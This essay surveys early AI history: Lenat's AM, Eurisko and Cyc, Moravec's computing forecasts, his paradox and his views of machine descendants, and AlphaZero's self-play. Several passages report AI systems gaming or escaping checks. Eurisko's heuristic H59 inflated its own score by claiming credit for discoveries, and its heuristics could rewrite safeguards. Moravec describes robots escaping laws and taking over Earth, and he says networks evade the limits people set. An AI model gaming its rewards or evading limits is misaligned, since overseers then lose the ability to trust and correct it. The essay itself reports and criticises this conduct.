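AM used heuristics to get from sets to prime numbers. One was that if a test fails ten times as often as it succeeds, a looser version might be more interesting. Few of the collections AM tried were equal, so it loosened equality to "has the same length as". Another heuristic then replaced every member of a collection with the same token, which made all collections of one size identical. Lenat named these strings of tokens "Numbers". AM then defined multiplication, inverted it to get the divisors of a number,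 and looked for extreme cases. Apart from 1, the numbers with the fewest divisors are the primes. AM also conjectured that every number has a unique prime factorisation and that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture.

AM had no concept of proof, so these remained conjectures. By Lenat's account, it also found no new mathematics on its own. After about 200 discoveries, it began to produce concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Johnson reported that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10%. Ideas had become harder to find, while the program's ability to find them stayed the same. Lenat thought the heuristics were at fault, because he had written them for sets and AM was now applying them to numbers. He added a few by hand, and the success rate rose slightly.

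### Rules that rewrite rules

Lenat's next idea was to let the program find the new heuristics, and his 1983 paper *EURISKO* explained how. Eurisko stored each heuristic as a record with slots, the same way it stored a number or a spaceship. It could therefore do anything to a heuristic that it could do to other concepts, even if the heuristic was about heuristics. Each record had a score between 0 and 1,000 for its usefulness to the program, which fell if work on the record wasted time.

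The paper follows one heuristic, H12, through a cycle. H12 had a quick test for whether it might be relevant to a task and a more careful test for whether it was.

1. H12 had often been successful, and another heuristic recommended generalising anything with such a record. Eurisko put that task on an agenda.
2. When the task came up, a further heuristic found that the quick test joined its conditions with AND. It made a copy of H12 with OR in place of AND, so that meeting any one condition was enough.
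3. Eurisko tried the copy. It passed the quick test much more often but the careful test no more often, and the quick test took about as long to run as before.
4. Eurisko deleted the copy and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Another prohibited any generalisation of the quick test.
5. Most of these were likely to be too sweeping, so the program followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. The first survived permanently, as did a variant of the second.

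This is a real but small case of a program improving its own methods, since Eurisko had learned to avoid one bad kind of edit. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting. These included 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful new ones specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat had also hoped that the program would rewrite the code that controlled its main loop, but every attempt produced bugs.

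### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success came in a tournament for Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Players had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet and had to follow more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship had about 50 adjustable features, and a fleet could include up to 100 ships, so no computer could try every design. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and gave the program a starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko then changed the fleet, simulated a battle between the old version and the new, and tried to turn the difference between winner and loser into a design rule. It ran for 1,300 hours and, according to Johnson, fought some 10,000 battles.

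The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Nearly all the human players brought about 20 ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, four exchanges of fire reduced the opponent to one ship and left Eurisko with 46. The fleet won the national championship in 1981, although no one on the project, including Lenat, had played the game before. The organisers then changed the rules, and a new fleet of fast, unarmoured ships won in 1982. Eurisko's general heuristic of choosing a nearly extreme design, but not the most extreme one, had carried over. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won again, so he stayed away.

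After every 12 hours or so of running Eurisko, Lenat deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He divided the credit for the win "about 60/40%" between himself and Eurisko, and wrote that neither could have won alone. The percentages are only his impression, but the program clearly did more than refine his ideas, because he started it with a fleet close to the one the game's designers had calculated to be best, and it ended up with a very different one.

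Eurisko mostly found loopholes. For example, under the rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat thought that the program's lack of common sense had helped, because it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like. He doubted that many of its findings would apply to real navies.

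Eurisko also found a loophole in its own scoring. One new heuristic, H59, rose almost to the maximum score, and Lenat at first could not see why. It was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a high-scoring conjecture. Safeguards were hard to maintain because the heuristics could alter the program's code, so Lenat finally put a small part of that code where they could not change it. Another heuristic rated all machine-made heuristics as terrible and called for their deletion. It was machine-made itself, and by luck it was among the first that Eurisko deleted.

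### Why the discoveries dried up

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown traced AM's early success to the way it represented ideas. AM stored the definition of each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp, and made new concepts by editing that code. Its definition of a set of sets, for instance, checked that a thing and each of its members were sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gave a definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible idea. Lisp is so closely tied to mathematics that small edits to its code often produce meaningful mathematics. Lenat wrote that, seen in this light, AM's success looked "much more like a fluke".

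The advantage disappeared as the definitions grew from two lines to half a page, since a random change to a long piece of code usually breaks it. Heuristics had this problem from the start, because many had conditions or actions more than a page long. For years, Lenat's attempts to make heuristics edit one another gave terrible results. He made progress by splitting each heuristic into dozens of specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. But a new field needs new kinds of slot. Eurisko defined about one new kind for every seven heuristics it found, though people had designed the original scheme and most of its later improvements.

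In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987), an MIT researcher who partly rebuilt both programs, found a more specific obstacle in the heuristic that had taken AM from collections to numbers. The heuristic could recognise only a few built-in ways in which lists differ, and the tokens it produced had no structure for it to work on again, so AM used it once and could never make another leap of that kind. Haase also pointed out that Lenat had supplied part of the discovery himself when he called the result "Numbers".

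A program can keep improving, then, only if it can use the results of one step in the next. Good takes this for granted, since his machine can do every kind of intellectual work. AM and Eurisko could take the next step only while their representation happened to suit it.

Critics also complained that nobody could tell which parts of AM had produced its results. In their case study *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued that the program performed impressively but that its techniques were too obscure to be a good foundation for other research. In 1987 the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to explain its results. Lenat had run some experiments for his thesis, such as removing concepts and adding plane geometry, but he described the program mainly in informal pseudocode, which led some critics to misunderstand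 it, according to Paraprogramming Dispatches' *Some documents on AM and EURISKO*. Accounts also differ on how AM discovered primes. In Johnson's account it searched for numbers with extremely few divisors, while in Haase's it found that some factorisations are pairs.

For decades outsiders could not examine Eurisko's code, because Lenat kept it private and later said he had no copy. In November 2023, a programmer who uses the name White_Flame searched for the AM file names given in Lenat's thesis. White_Flame explained in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the search led to an archive of Stanford's old computer files, which had kept Lenat's files, including both programs, behind a password until his death. In *EURISKO*, another programmer, seveno4, published a version of Eurisko that runs on a modern revival of Lenat's Lisp system.

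The recovery shows that Eurisko was a working program, which had been in doubt because of the secrecy around it. It has not yet shown how much the program contributed to the Traveller victory. *Eurisko lives*, posted on a Traveller forum the year after Lenat's death, reported that the people restoring the code had promised to release the Traveller part later. With that part working, someone could repeat the fleet design without deleting any heuristics along the way and see whether the program still found a winning fleet. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) recommends tests of this type, in which researchers remove a component and measure what the system can no longer do, for any system that seems to invent new concepts.

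### Writing down common sense

Lenat instead concluded from the two programs that a program cannot explore on its own for long without common sense, and that it needs a critical mass of such knowledge before it can learn much more. For example, people know that someone who has died will not be at work the next day, but encyclopedias don't state this. In 1984 Lenat started Cyc to write down millions of such facts by hand.

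Lenat expected the manual work to end. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), quoting an essay by Yuxi Liu, describes his prediction that the collection would become a "knowledge pump". Once people had primed it, Cyc would learn by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments. This was another plan for a feedback loop, this time using knowledge instead of heuristics, in which Cyc would learn more easily the more it knew.

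Cyc stores its knowledge as statements in formal logic and combines them to reach conclusions. It began with records and slots like Eurisko's, along with if-then rules. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), by Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, recounts that by the late 1980s Cyc used a richer logical language called CycL. Most statements hold only by default and within a context, called a microtheory. "Vampires drink blood" can be true in a microtheory about horror films without affecting one about biology. Before a statement was added, someone checked that it was correct by default, general enough, and in the right context.

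General statements save a lot of writing. Ten thousand biological groups form about 50 million pairs, and entering a statement like "no mouse is a moose" for each pair that does not overlap would be impractical. Cyc can instead use one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is known to include the other. But searching a long chain of such rules takes time, so Cyc's designers separated what it should know from how it could find answers quickly, and wrote many specialised reasoning methods for the second.

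Lenat reported in *CYC* (1995) that the project had taken a person-century of work and contained about a million hand-made statements. Liu, in *Cyc*, put the total after 40 years at 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. These figures allow a rough test of the knowledge pump. Cyc gained about 10,000 statements per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 afterwards. If Cyc had begun to teach itself, the second rate should be many times the first. The comparison is crude because one good rule can replace millions of facts, but it shows no sign of runaway growth.

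Liu judged that Cyc had failed, and that the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, made matters worse because outsiders had no evidence of general intelligence. The system did find some customers. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* described a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for medical studies. A doctor could ask for "patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", a heart operation, and the system was meant to give its reasons for each patient it chose. This is a useful product, but people had to add medical knowledge and a new interface for it, so it is far from the machine that would learn everything else by reading.

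### The bitter lesson

In 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offered an explanation for why projects like these tend to be overtaken. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first and which they find satisfying. Then progress levels off, and a more general method does better by using much more computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to benefit from more computing without limit.

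His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Deep Blue won at chess mainly through massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Go programs combined search with learning by self-play, a method that the section on AlphaZero describes.

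Cyc fits the pattern well, although Sutton did not use it as an example. Large language models now acquire much everyday knowledge by reading, as Lenat had wanted Cyc to do, without anyone first writing out 30 million statements for them. Eurisko fits the pattern only partly. It won at Traveller by searching for 1,300 hours, the sort of method Sutton recommends, but its progress depended on a language for heuristics that people had to keep redesigning.

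The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. For example, the networks that succeeded in computer vision worked partly because people had built in the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in an image. Sutton's essay had already allowed for a few such assumptions, and they are small compared with what people built into Cyc. Still, Brooks's point shows that generality is a matter of degree, and that Sutton's lesson doesn't specify how much knowledge to build in.

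Other defenders of symbolic methods care less about which approach scores higher. Lenat and Marcus argued that a language model keeps almost none of its knowledge or reasoning in explicit form, while Cyc stores both in a form people can inspect. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram agreed with Lenat that useful AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge of the world. More than 50 researchers discussed a successor to Cyc at a 2025 workshop. The resulting paper, *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), acknowledges that language models do very well on tasks that require knowledge of the world, but objects that this knowledge is mostly implicit. It also notes that commercial databases of facts, such as Google's knowledge graph, have succeeded largely by leaving out everyday common sense.

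The case for explicit knowledge is strongest when a mistake would be serious and someone has to check the answer, as in choosing patients for a study. A language model could propose the answer and a symbolic system could test it. That would make good use of Cyc's reasoning, but the test could cover only the knowledge already entered in Cyc. A language model could also draft new statements for Cyc much faster than its staff ever did, although Cycorp would still have to check each one by hand.

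## Hans Moravec's forecast of robots with human intelligence

Hans Moravec was working on a robot at Stanford while Lenat was writing AM there. Lenat concluded that programs like Eurisko lacked knowledge, but Moravec thought they lacked computing power. He estimated how much computing a human brain does, worked out when a machine of equal power would become affordable, and drew up a timetable for robots as intelligent as people. The hardware arrived roughly when he expected, but the robots are behind schedule. Abstract reasoning, which he expected last, developed before the other abilities.

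### The Stanford Cart

The Stanford Cart was a metal board on bicycle wheels with a television camera on top. Moravec took it over as a doctoral student of John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", and made it one of the first vehicles to navigate by camera. At each stop, the camera slid along a short rail and took nine pictures. The program picked out small, distinctive patches in one picture, such as the corner of a chair, and searched for the same patches in the others. When a camera moves sideways, near objects shift more than distant ones, so the program could calculate each patch's distance from the size of its shift. It marked the patches on a map as obstacles, planned a path around them, drove the Cart about a metre and started again.

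The Cart stood still for 10 to 15 minutes before each metre it travelled, according to 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of Moravec's career. Crossing a 20-metre room could take five hours. The program tended to miss objects with plain surfaces because they gave it nothing to match. Outdoors, the shadows moved while it was still processing the pictures.

The computer executed about a million instructions per second, or 1 MIPS, so each metre took some 600 to 900 million instructions. The program gave the Cart only enough vision to avoid chairs, and running it at walking pace, about a metre per second, would have required a computer several hundred times as fast.

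Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that McCarthy thought existing computers were powerful enough for human-level AI and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec, however, came to believe that a brain does about ten million times as much computing as those machines could. He told an interviewer in 2026 that this disagreement was his main reason for writing books for the public.

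### Moravec's paradox

Computers of the Cart's era could play respectable chess and solve calculus problems, but they could not guide a robot across a room full of chairs in real time, which a toddler does without thinking. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This contrast is now called Moravec's paradox. *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial* (Handley, 2026) gives recognising a face and handling an object as examples of tasks that are simple for small children and hard for machines.

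Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have had to see, move and find food for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has given them large, efficient neural circuits for it. These circuits work without conscious effort, so people don't notice how much they do. Abstract thought is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, and the website Mind Matters pointed out that people have been thinking about chess strategy for little more than a thousand years. We do this kind of thinking slowly, using circuits that evolved for other purposes. A task that feels effortless can therefore need billions of operations, far more than some tasks that feel hard.

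If Moravec's explanation is right, people's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to what machines will do next, and the AI researchers of McCarthy's generation started with the part of intelligence that needs the least computing. Another possible explanation is a shortage of data. People have written down millions of chess games and an enormous amount of text, but nobody has a comparable record of the muscle movements involved in tying a shoe. Tying a shoe might be harder for a program that learns from examples simply because it has fewer of them. More computing power should close the gap if Moravec is right, but if data is also lacking, someone has to collect it. Face recognition, now routine on phones, doesn't show which explanation is right, because it improved when researchers got both faster chips and huge collections of labelled photographs.

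### From the retina to the brain

To say how much power a robot would need, Moravec had to express the work of nerve tissue in computer instructions. He used the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. In Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the calculation goes as follows:

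1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each one reports on a small patch of the image, indicating an edge or a movement there.
2. The retina processes about ten images per second, which makes ten million detections per second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000 million instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
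4. The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
5. Multiplying the two gives 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second, for the whole brain.

The result is rough. In a later version, which the Foresight Institute quotes, Moravec compared the weight of the retina's circuitry, 0.02 grams, with that of the brain, 1,500 grams. The ratio of 75,000 would give 75 million MIPS, which he rounded up to 100 million.

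He had made lower estimates before:

| Estimate | Operations per second | How he got it | When the hardware would be available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10<sup>12</sup> | Counted switching operations in the brain | In about ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| 1988 | 10<sup>13</sup> | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | In a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030 |
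| Late 1990s | 10<sup>14</sup> | Retina, scaled up by volume | In a $1,000 personal computer by about 2030 |

Moravec switched from neuron count to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This raised the computing target tenfold but hardly moved the date, since the price of computing had fallen faster in the 1990s than he expected. Even without that faster fall, a tenfold error would have delayed the forecast by less than seven years if computing power per dollar doubles every two years.

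The usual objection is that neurons are far more complicated than such figures imply. Moravec's answer was that he measured what a piece of tissue accomplishes, not what happens inside each cell. A program can reproduce a retinal neuron's contribution to detecting an edge in a few instructions, however elaborate the neuron's chemistry. This argument works for the retina as long as most of its output concerns edges and movements. Extending it to the rest of the brain requires assuming that a gram of cortex does about as much useful computing as a gram of retina. That is harder to defend, because the cortex rewires itself in response to experience through much of life, and the retina does this much less.

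Moravec used chess to support his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and the machine played about as well as Garry Kasparov. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov used his brain for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This is weak evidence, because nobody had measured that efficiency and almost any other fraction would have sounded equally plausible. Chess programs have also since become much stronger on much cheaper hardware, so the computing power needed for a given skill depends heavily on the software.

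Later estimates use more neuroscience than Moravec's but are still imprecise. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, compared several methods and found that most of the results lay between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup>, ten times Moravec's figure, would be enough to match the brain's performance with the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10<sup>21</sup>. Simulating the brain's mechanisms takes more computation than matching its performance. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that a real-time simulation of the brain's firing neurons would take about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, and that including the detailed electrical behaviour of each cell would take 10<sup>22</sup>.

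### Hardware dates and robot dates

Moravec made separate forecasts of when the hardware for human-level intelligence would be affordable and when machines would think as well as people. *Mind Children* gave the hardware dates in the table above, but elsewhere it predicted "human equivalence in 40 years", which meant intelligent machines by about 2028. Commentators often confuse the two forecasts. Handley, for example, gives 2028 as the date when computers would match the brain's processing power. In Platt (1995), *Superhumanism*, an interview in *Wired*, Moravec expected robots with human-level intelligence by 2040, later than he had forecast in *Mind Children*. In 1998, he still expected cheap machines to have the hardware in the 2020s.

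Computers reached the speeds Moravec forecast earlier than he expected. In 2004, as he noted at the time, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, meeting the target he had set in 1988 for a supercomputer six years early. Personal computers also reached his target early. A graphics card that sold for $700 in 2017 could do 10<sup>13</sup> arithmetic operations per second, and one that sold for $1,600 in 2022 came close to 10<sup>14</sup>. Arithmetic on a graphics card is not quite the same as the general instructions Moravec counted, although it suits neural networks very well. Memory has lagged behind. Moravec thought a human-scale machine would need about 100 million megabytes, some 4,000 times as much as the 2022 card holds.

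The 2004 supercomputer also offers a test of Moravec's broader thesis, argued in his 1998 paper, that AI programs improve as fast as researchers get faster hardware. As evidence, he could point to the 1990s, when robots began to drive long distances soon after their computers became a hundred times faster. But no human-level program followed when a machine reached his 1988 estimate of the brain's power. Moravec explained the lack of human-level robots by saying that such machines were not available for robotics work. Another reason is that his estimate covered only part of the computation needed.

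### Running a mind and training one

Moravec calculated the computing power needed to run a mind that already exists. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a set of interview questions drafted largely by AI, asks him about this. Present-day AI uses an enormous amount of computing to train a system, so that running it afterwards takes fairly little.

The difference is large even if we count a person's whole upbringing as training. A brain that performs 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second for 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 30 years, performs

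10<sup>14</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

The largest training runs now use up to roughly 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a thousand times as many as one brain performs in a lifetime. The 2004 supercomputer would have needed more than 300 years to perform the brain's lifetime total, and more than 300,000 years to complete a training run of that size.

Finishing such a run in a hundred days requires about 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, equivalent to more than 100,000 human brains by Moravec's estimate. At his forecast price of $1,000 per brain equivalent, the hardware would cost over $100 million. The cheap computer in his forecast might therefore be powerful enough to run a human-level mind but not to create one.

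Part of the gap may come from evolution, which shaped much of the brain before the person was born, while a neural network starts out almost random. Networks also seem to learn less from each example than people do, and a language model is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, since a single network learns more languages and subjects than any person does.

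Because of this gap, if each copy of the finished system needed 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, the computers that trained it could run about 100,000 copies as soon as training succeeded. The Foresight Institute had raised a related possibility, that someone would discover the "secret sauce" of AI when the power to run a human mind was already cheap and plentiful. Moravec expected human-level robots to come at the end of a gradual development, but with this much hardware already available, their minds could arrive in large numbers all at once.

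### Lizards, mice, monkeys and people

In his late-1990s timetable, Moravec divided the development of robots into four generations and compared each with an animal:

| Generation | Date | Computing power | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2010 | 3,000 MIPS | Moves around ordinary rooms, recognises and handles objects, and runs programs for many different chores |
| Mouse | 2020 | 100,000 MIPS | Learns on the job from signals of success and failure |
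| Monkey | 2030 | 3 million MIPS | Keeps a model of the world, including people, and rehearses tasks in it before acting |
| Human | 2040 | 100 million MIPS | Reasons abstractly and draws general conclusions |

Each step multiplies computing power by about 30 in ten years, doubling it roughly every two years. Moravec called even the first generation "universal robots" because one machine would do many jobs by switching programs, as a personal computer does. He expected sales of each generation to pay for the development of the next.

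Computers were powerful enough in time for the lizard-level robot that Moravec had forecast for 2010, but the robot itself was not ready. By his reckoning, a personal computer of 2008 matched about a tenth of a gram of brain, or 5,000 MIPS. The household robots on sale in 2010 were mostly simple vacuum cleaners, and that year a research robot at Berkeley needed about 25 minutes to fold one towel. In 2026, sixteen years after his date for a robot that could do many chores, Moravec said that his newest robot vacuum cleaner was the first to do what he had expected of such a machine in the 1980s.

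In 2020, shops sold no household robot that learned new chores from its own successes and failures. A few laboratory robots learned difficult skills, though often in simulation and with far more practice than a mouse would need. That year's most notable AI system, the language model GPT-3, wrote passable essays but had no body. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* asks where it belongs in the sequence of lizard, mouse, monkey and human. There is no good answer, because GPT-3 had some of the fourth generation's command of language but lacked the first generation's ability to pick up a cup.

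Moravec's date for robots with a monkey's intelligence is still more than three years away, and his date for human intelligence is fourteen years away, but the order he predicted has already proved wrong. Language models write code, pass examinations and reason well, while robots struggle with ordinary physical tasks. Moravec put reasoning at the end of his timetable, although his own paradox implies that it needs the least computing.

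Moravec expected this order because reasoning programs of the 1980s manipulated symbols without knowing much about the things they stood for. He thought robots would supply this knowledge by developing from perception and movement towards reasoning, as animals had done, and could then be combined with the reasoning programs. In *Mind Children* he compared this to the "golden spike" that completed the American transcontinental railway. Language models instead got much of the missing knowledge from text, without robots. A later section examines how much a machine misses by having no body. If engineers can use the same networks to control robots, reasoning and robotics may still be combined, but mostly through progress in reasoning.

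The market for robots also failed to develop as Moravec had hoped. He left academic life to build self-steering industrial vehicles at Seegrid, a company he co-founded. In 2004 the vehicles' onboard computers could perform about a billion operations per second, which he compared to the brainpower of a guppy. The vehicles were useful, but sales of such machines never financed the development of more intelligent ones. The chips that now run neural networks were instead developed largely for video games.

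### The interview of 2026

Moravec stopped publishing and giving talks a few years after his second book, *Robot*, came out in 1999. He later explained that he had grown tired of travelling to persuade people, and wanted to build the future instead of predicting it. In April 2026 he agreed to talk to New York magazine's Intelligencer. He was 77, lived in a retirement community in Pennsylvania, and had myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. He spent much of the day discussing nuclear power and starships with ChatGPT.

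Moravec stands by his forecast in both accounts of the interview, but they differ slightly on how he judges the pace of AI. 虎嗅网 reports him as saying that things are roughly on track and won't take much longer, while Handley reports that he finds progress faster than expected.

Moravec was much more surprised by the form AI took. He had expected engineers to build advanced AI from modules designed for particular abilities, with other modules to permit or forbid certain kinds of behaviour. Neural networks instead develop their abilities from data. Geoffrey Hinton worked on them at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, on the same corridor as Moravec, who didn't take them seriously. Moravec thought researchers were imitating the brain without understanding it, much as people in a cargo cult build a control tower out of bamboo and expect aircraft to land.

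That objection was odd coming from him, because critics had said something similar about his own idea that enough computing would lead to intelligence. Both he and his critics underestimated what a simple method could do with a lot of computing power. The outcome fits McCarthy's view even less well, since he expected a modest computer to be enough once someone had the right theory. But McCarthy was right that faster machines would also need new ideas. Those ideas turned out to be ways of training large networks, and they explain much less about how intelligence works than he had hoped.

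### Machines as descendants

Like Good, Moravec expected robots with human-level intelligence to design better machines. He thought robots would then take over the economy and spread into space. *Mind Children*, in a passage available on organism.earth, describes a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

He considered this a kind of inheritance. Besides genes, people pass on language, tools and knowledge, which change much faster. Printing and later inventions sped this up further. Moravec thought that machines carrying on human culture without human genes would be our descendants in the way that matters most, and that we should be proud of them. In 1987 he wrote that machines would mature into "something transcending everything we know" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*). People would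 live off the machines' labour for a while and then quietly fade away, like elderly parents whose children have left home.

In the 1995 interview, Moravec described a less peaceful ending. Strict laws control the robot companies, which support humanity in comfortable retirement. Some machines move into space, escape those laws and evolve into "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". They eventually return and turn everything on Earth into more machines. He still thought this future was desirable and said the robots would preserve a memory of the people who made them.

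Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, according to Elon University's collection of predictions. In a debate in Germany, he told Moravec that they were talking about the genocide of biological humanity. Moravec remembered thinking that no species lasts forever. That is true, but it doesn't answer Weizenbaum, because killing people is wrong even though everyone dies eventually.

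Moravec could reply that in his peaceful version nobody kills anyone. People live well, and the species ends because they have fewer children or choose to become machines. This reply depends on people having a real choice, and they have none in the story of the returning wildlife. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* makes a related complaint about such thinkers, finding their prediction that humanity will end less remarkable than their "wholehearted advocacy" of it. Moravec's evidence about retinas and computer prices supports at most his forecast, and a correct forecast is not necessarily a reason to help it come true.

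Moravec thought the machines would have experiences. He imagined a surgeon replacing a brain piece by piece with electronics that did the same job, and argued that the patient's mind would survive because it would still work the same way. The mathematician Roger Penrose, who believes that human understanding involves something no computation can reproduce, twice used the word "horrific" about Moravec's ideas in a long review. If Penrose is right, our machine descendants might fill the galaxy with activity without feeling anything. Someone who accepts the surgical argument could still doubt that it applies to a language model, which is not a copy of a brain.

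*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) places Moravec in a tradition that regards the body as a defect for technology to repair. Moravec told Vinge in 1982 that he intended to ride the curve of machine progress, but he now says he never really expected to live long enough to move his mind into a computer. He no longer wants to, because it sounds uncomfortable and somewhat painful.

The comparison with parents and children also depended on people having some say in what the children were like. In 1995 Moravec said that "everything will depend on the way in which we create it", and that writing the laws for these machines would be the most important thing humanity ever did. He believed then that engineers would choose every detail of a robot's motives. By 2026 he no longer believed this. He told his interviewer that networks already find ways around the limits people set for them, so such limits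 won't work very well, and that we will have to make way for the machines regardless. Language models resemble us more closely in one respect than the robots he imagined, since they learn from what people have written. But parents with no influence over what their children want have less reason to expect a peaceful retirement, and Moravec gave no new reason to expect one.

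## From AlphaZero to the mathematics of 2026

Machines have gone furthest beyond the best people in reasoning, the ability Moravec put last in his timetable. They did so first in board games and then in mathematics. In both fields a computer can check a result quickly and reliably, so programs could learn from their own attempts without anyone marking the work.

### Learning from self-play

AlphaGo was the first strong Go program. It learned partly from thousands of human games before it beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, according to Google DeepMind (2017), the laboratory that built it. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), a summary of DeepMind's research paper, notes that it was given no human games or rules of thumb for good play. In three days it played 4.9 million games against itself. It then beat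 the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Their program, AlphaZero, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and it learns like this:

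1. The network looks at a position and produces a probability for each legal move, together with an estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
2. The program explores hundreds of continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried. The network judges the position at the end of each line.
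3. The program counts how often the search tried each move and uses the counts to choose the move it plays. Since promising moves attract more visits, the counts are usually a better guide than the network's first guess.
4. When the game ends, the rules give the result: −1, 0 or +1.
5. Training adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual result, and its move probabilities closer to the search's counts. The improved network then plays more games.

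Training does this by reducing a single number, the loss:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)<sup>2</sup> − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖<sup>2</sup>

Here *z* is the result of the game and *v* is the network's estimate of it. The second term compares the network's probability for each move, *p*, with the share of visits the search gave that move, *π*. The last term discourages extreme values in the network's parameters, *θ*.

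Suppose the network gives a sacrifice a probability of 10% and a quiet move 90%, but the search makes 60% of its visits to the sacrifice and 40% to the quiet move. The second term is then 1.42. It would be 0.67, the lowest possible value, if the network had also given the moves 60% and 40%, so training moves the probabilities toward those values. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts from a better guess and can look further ahead.

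AlphaZero began with random moves. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours and the shogi champion Elmo after less than two. In Go, it needed eight hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. After the full training, DeepMind held matches of 100 games:

| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
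| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

The training times are short because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play the games. One chip would have taken about five years for the chess games alone.

Chess programmers objected that limited memory and a fixed minute per move had put Stockfish at a disadvantage. DeepMind responded with a 1,000-game match under conditions closer to a tournament, and AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network had learned which moves were worth considering. People had written that kind of judgement into earlier chess programs by hand. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement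 learning, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong, although the method had been applied to only three board games.

### Why the loop levelled off

Self-play is a feedback loop in which a stronger player produces better games to learn from, and these make it stronger still. But AlphaZero's rating rose steeply at first in all three games and then flattened. In chess it passed Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps and gained comparatively little from the rest. This is partly because perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, and a player's rating cannot rise far above its rivals' when hardly anyone loses.

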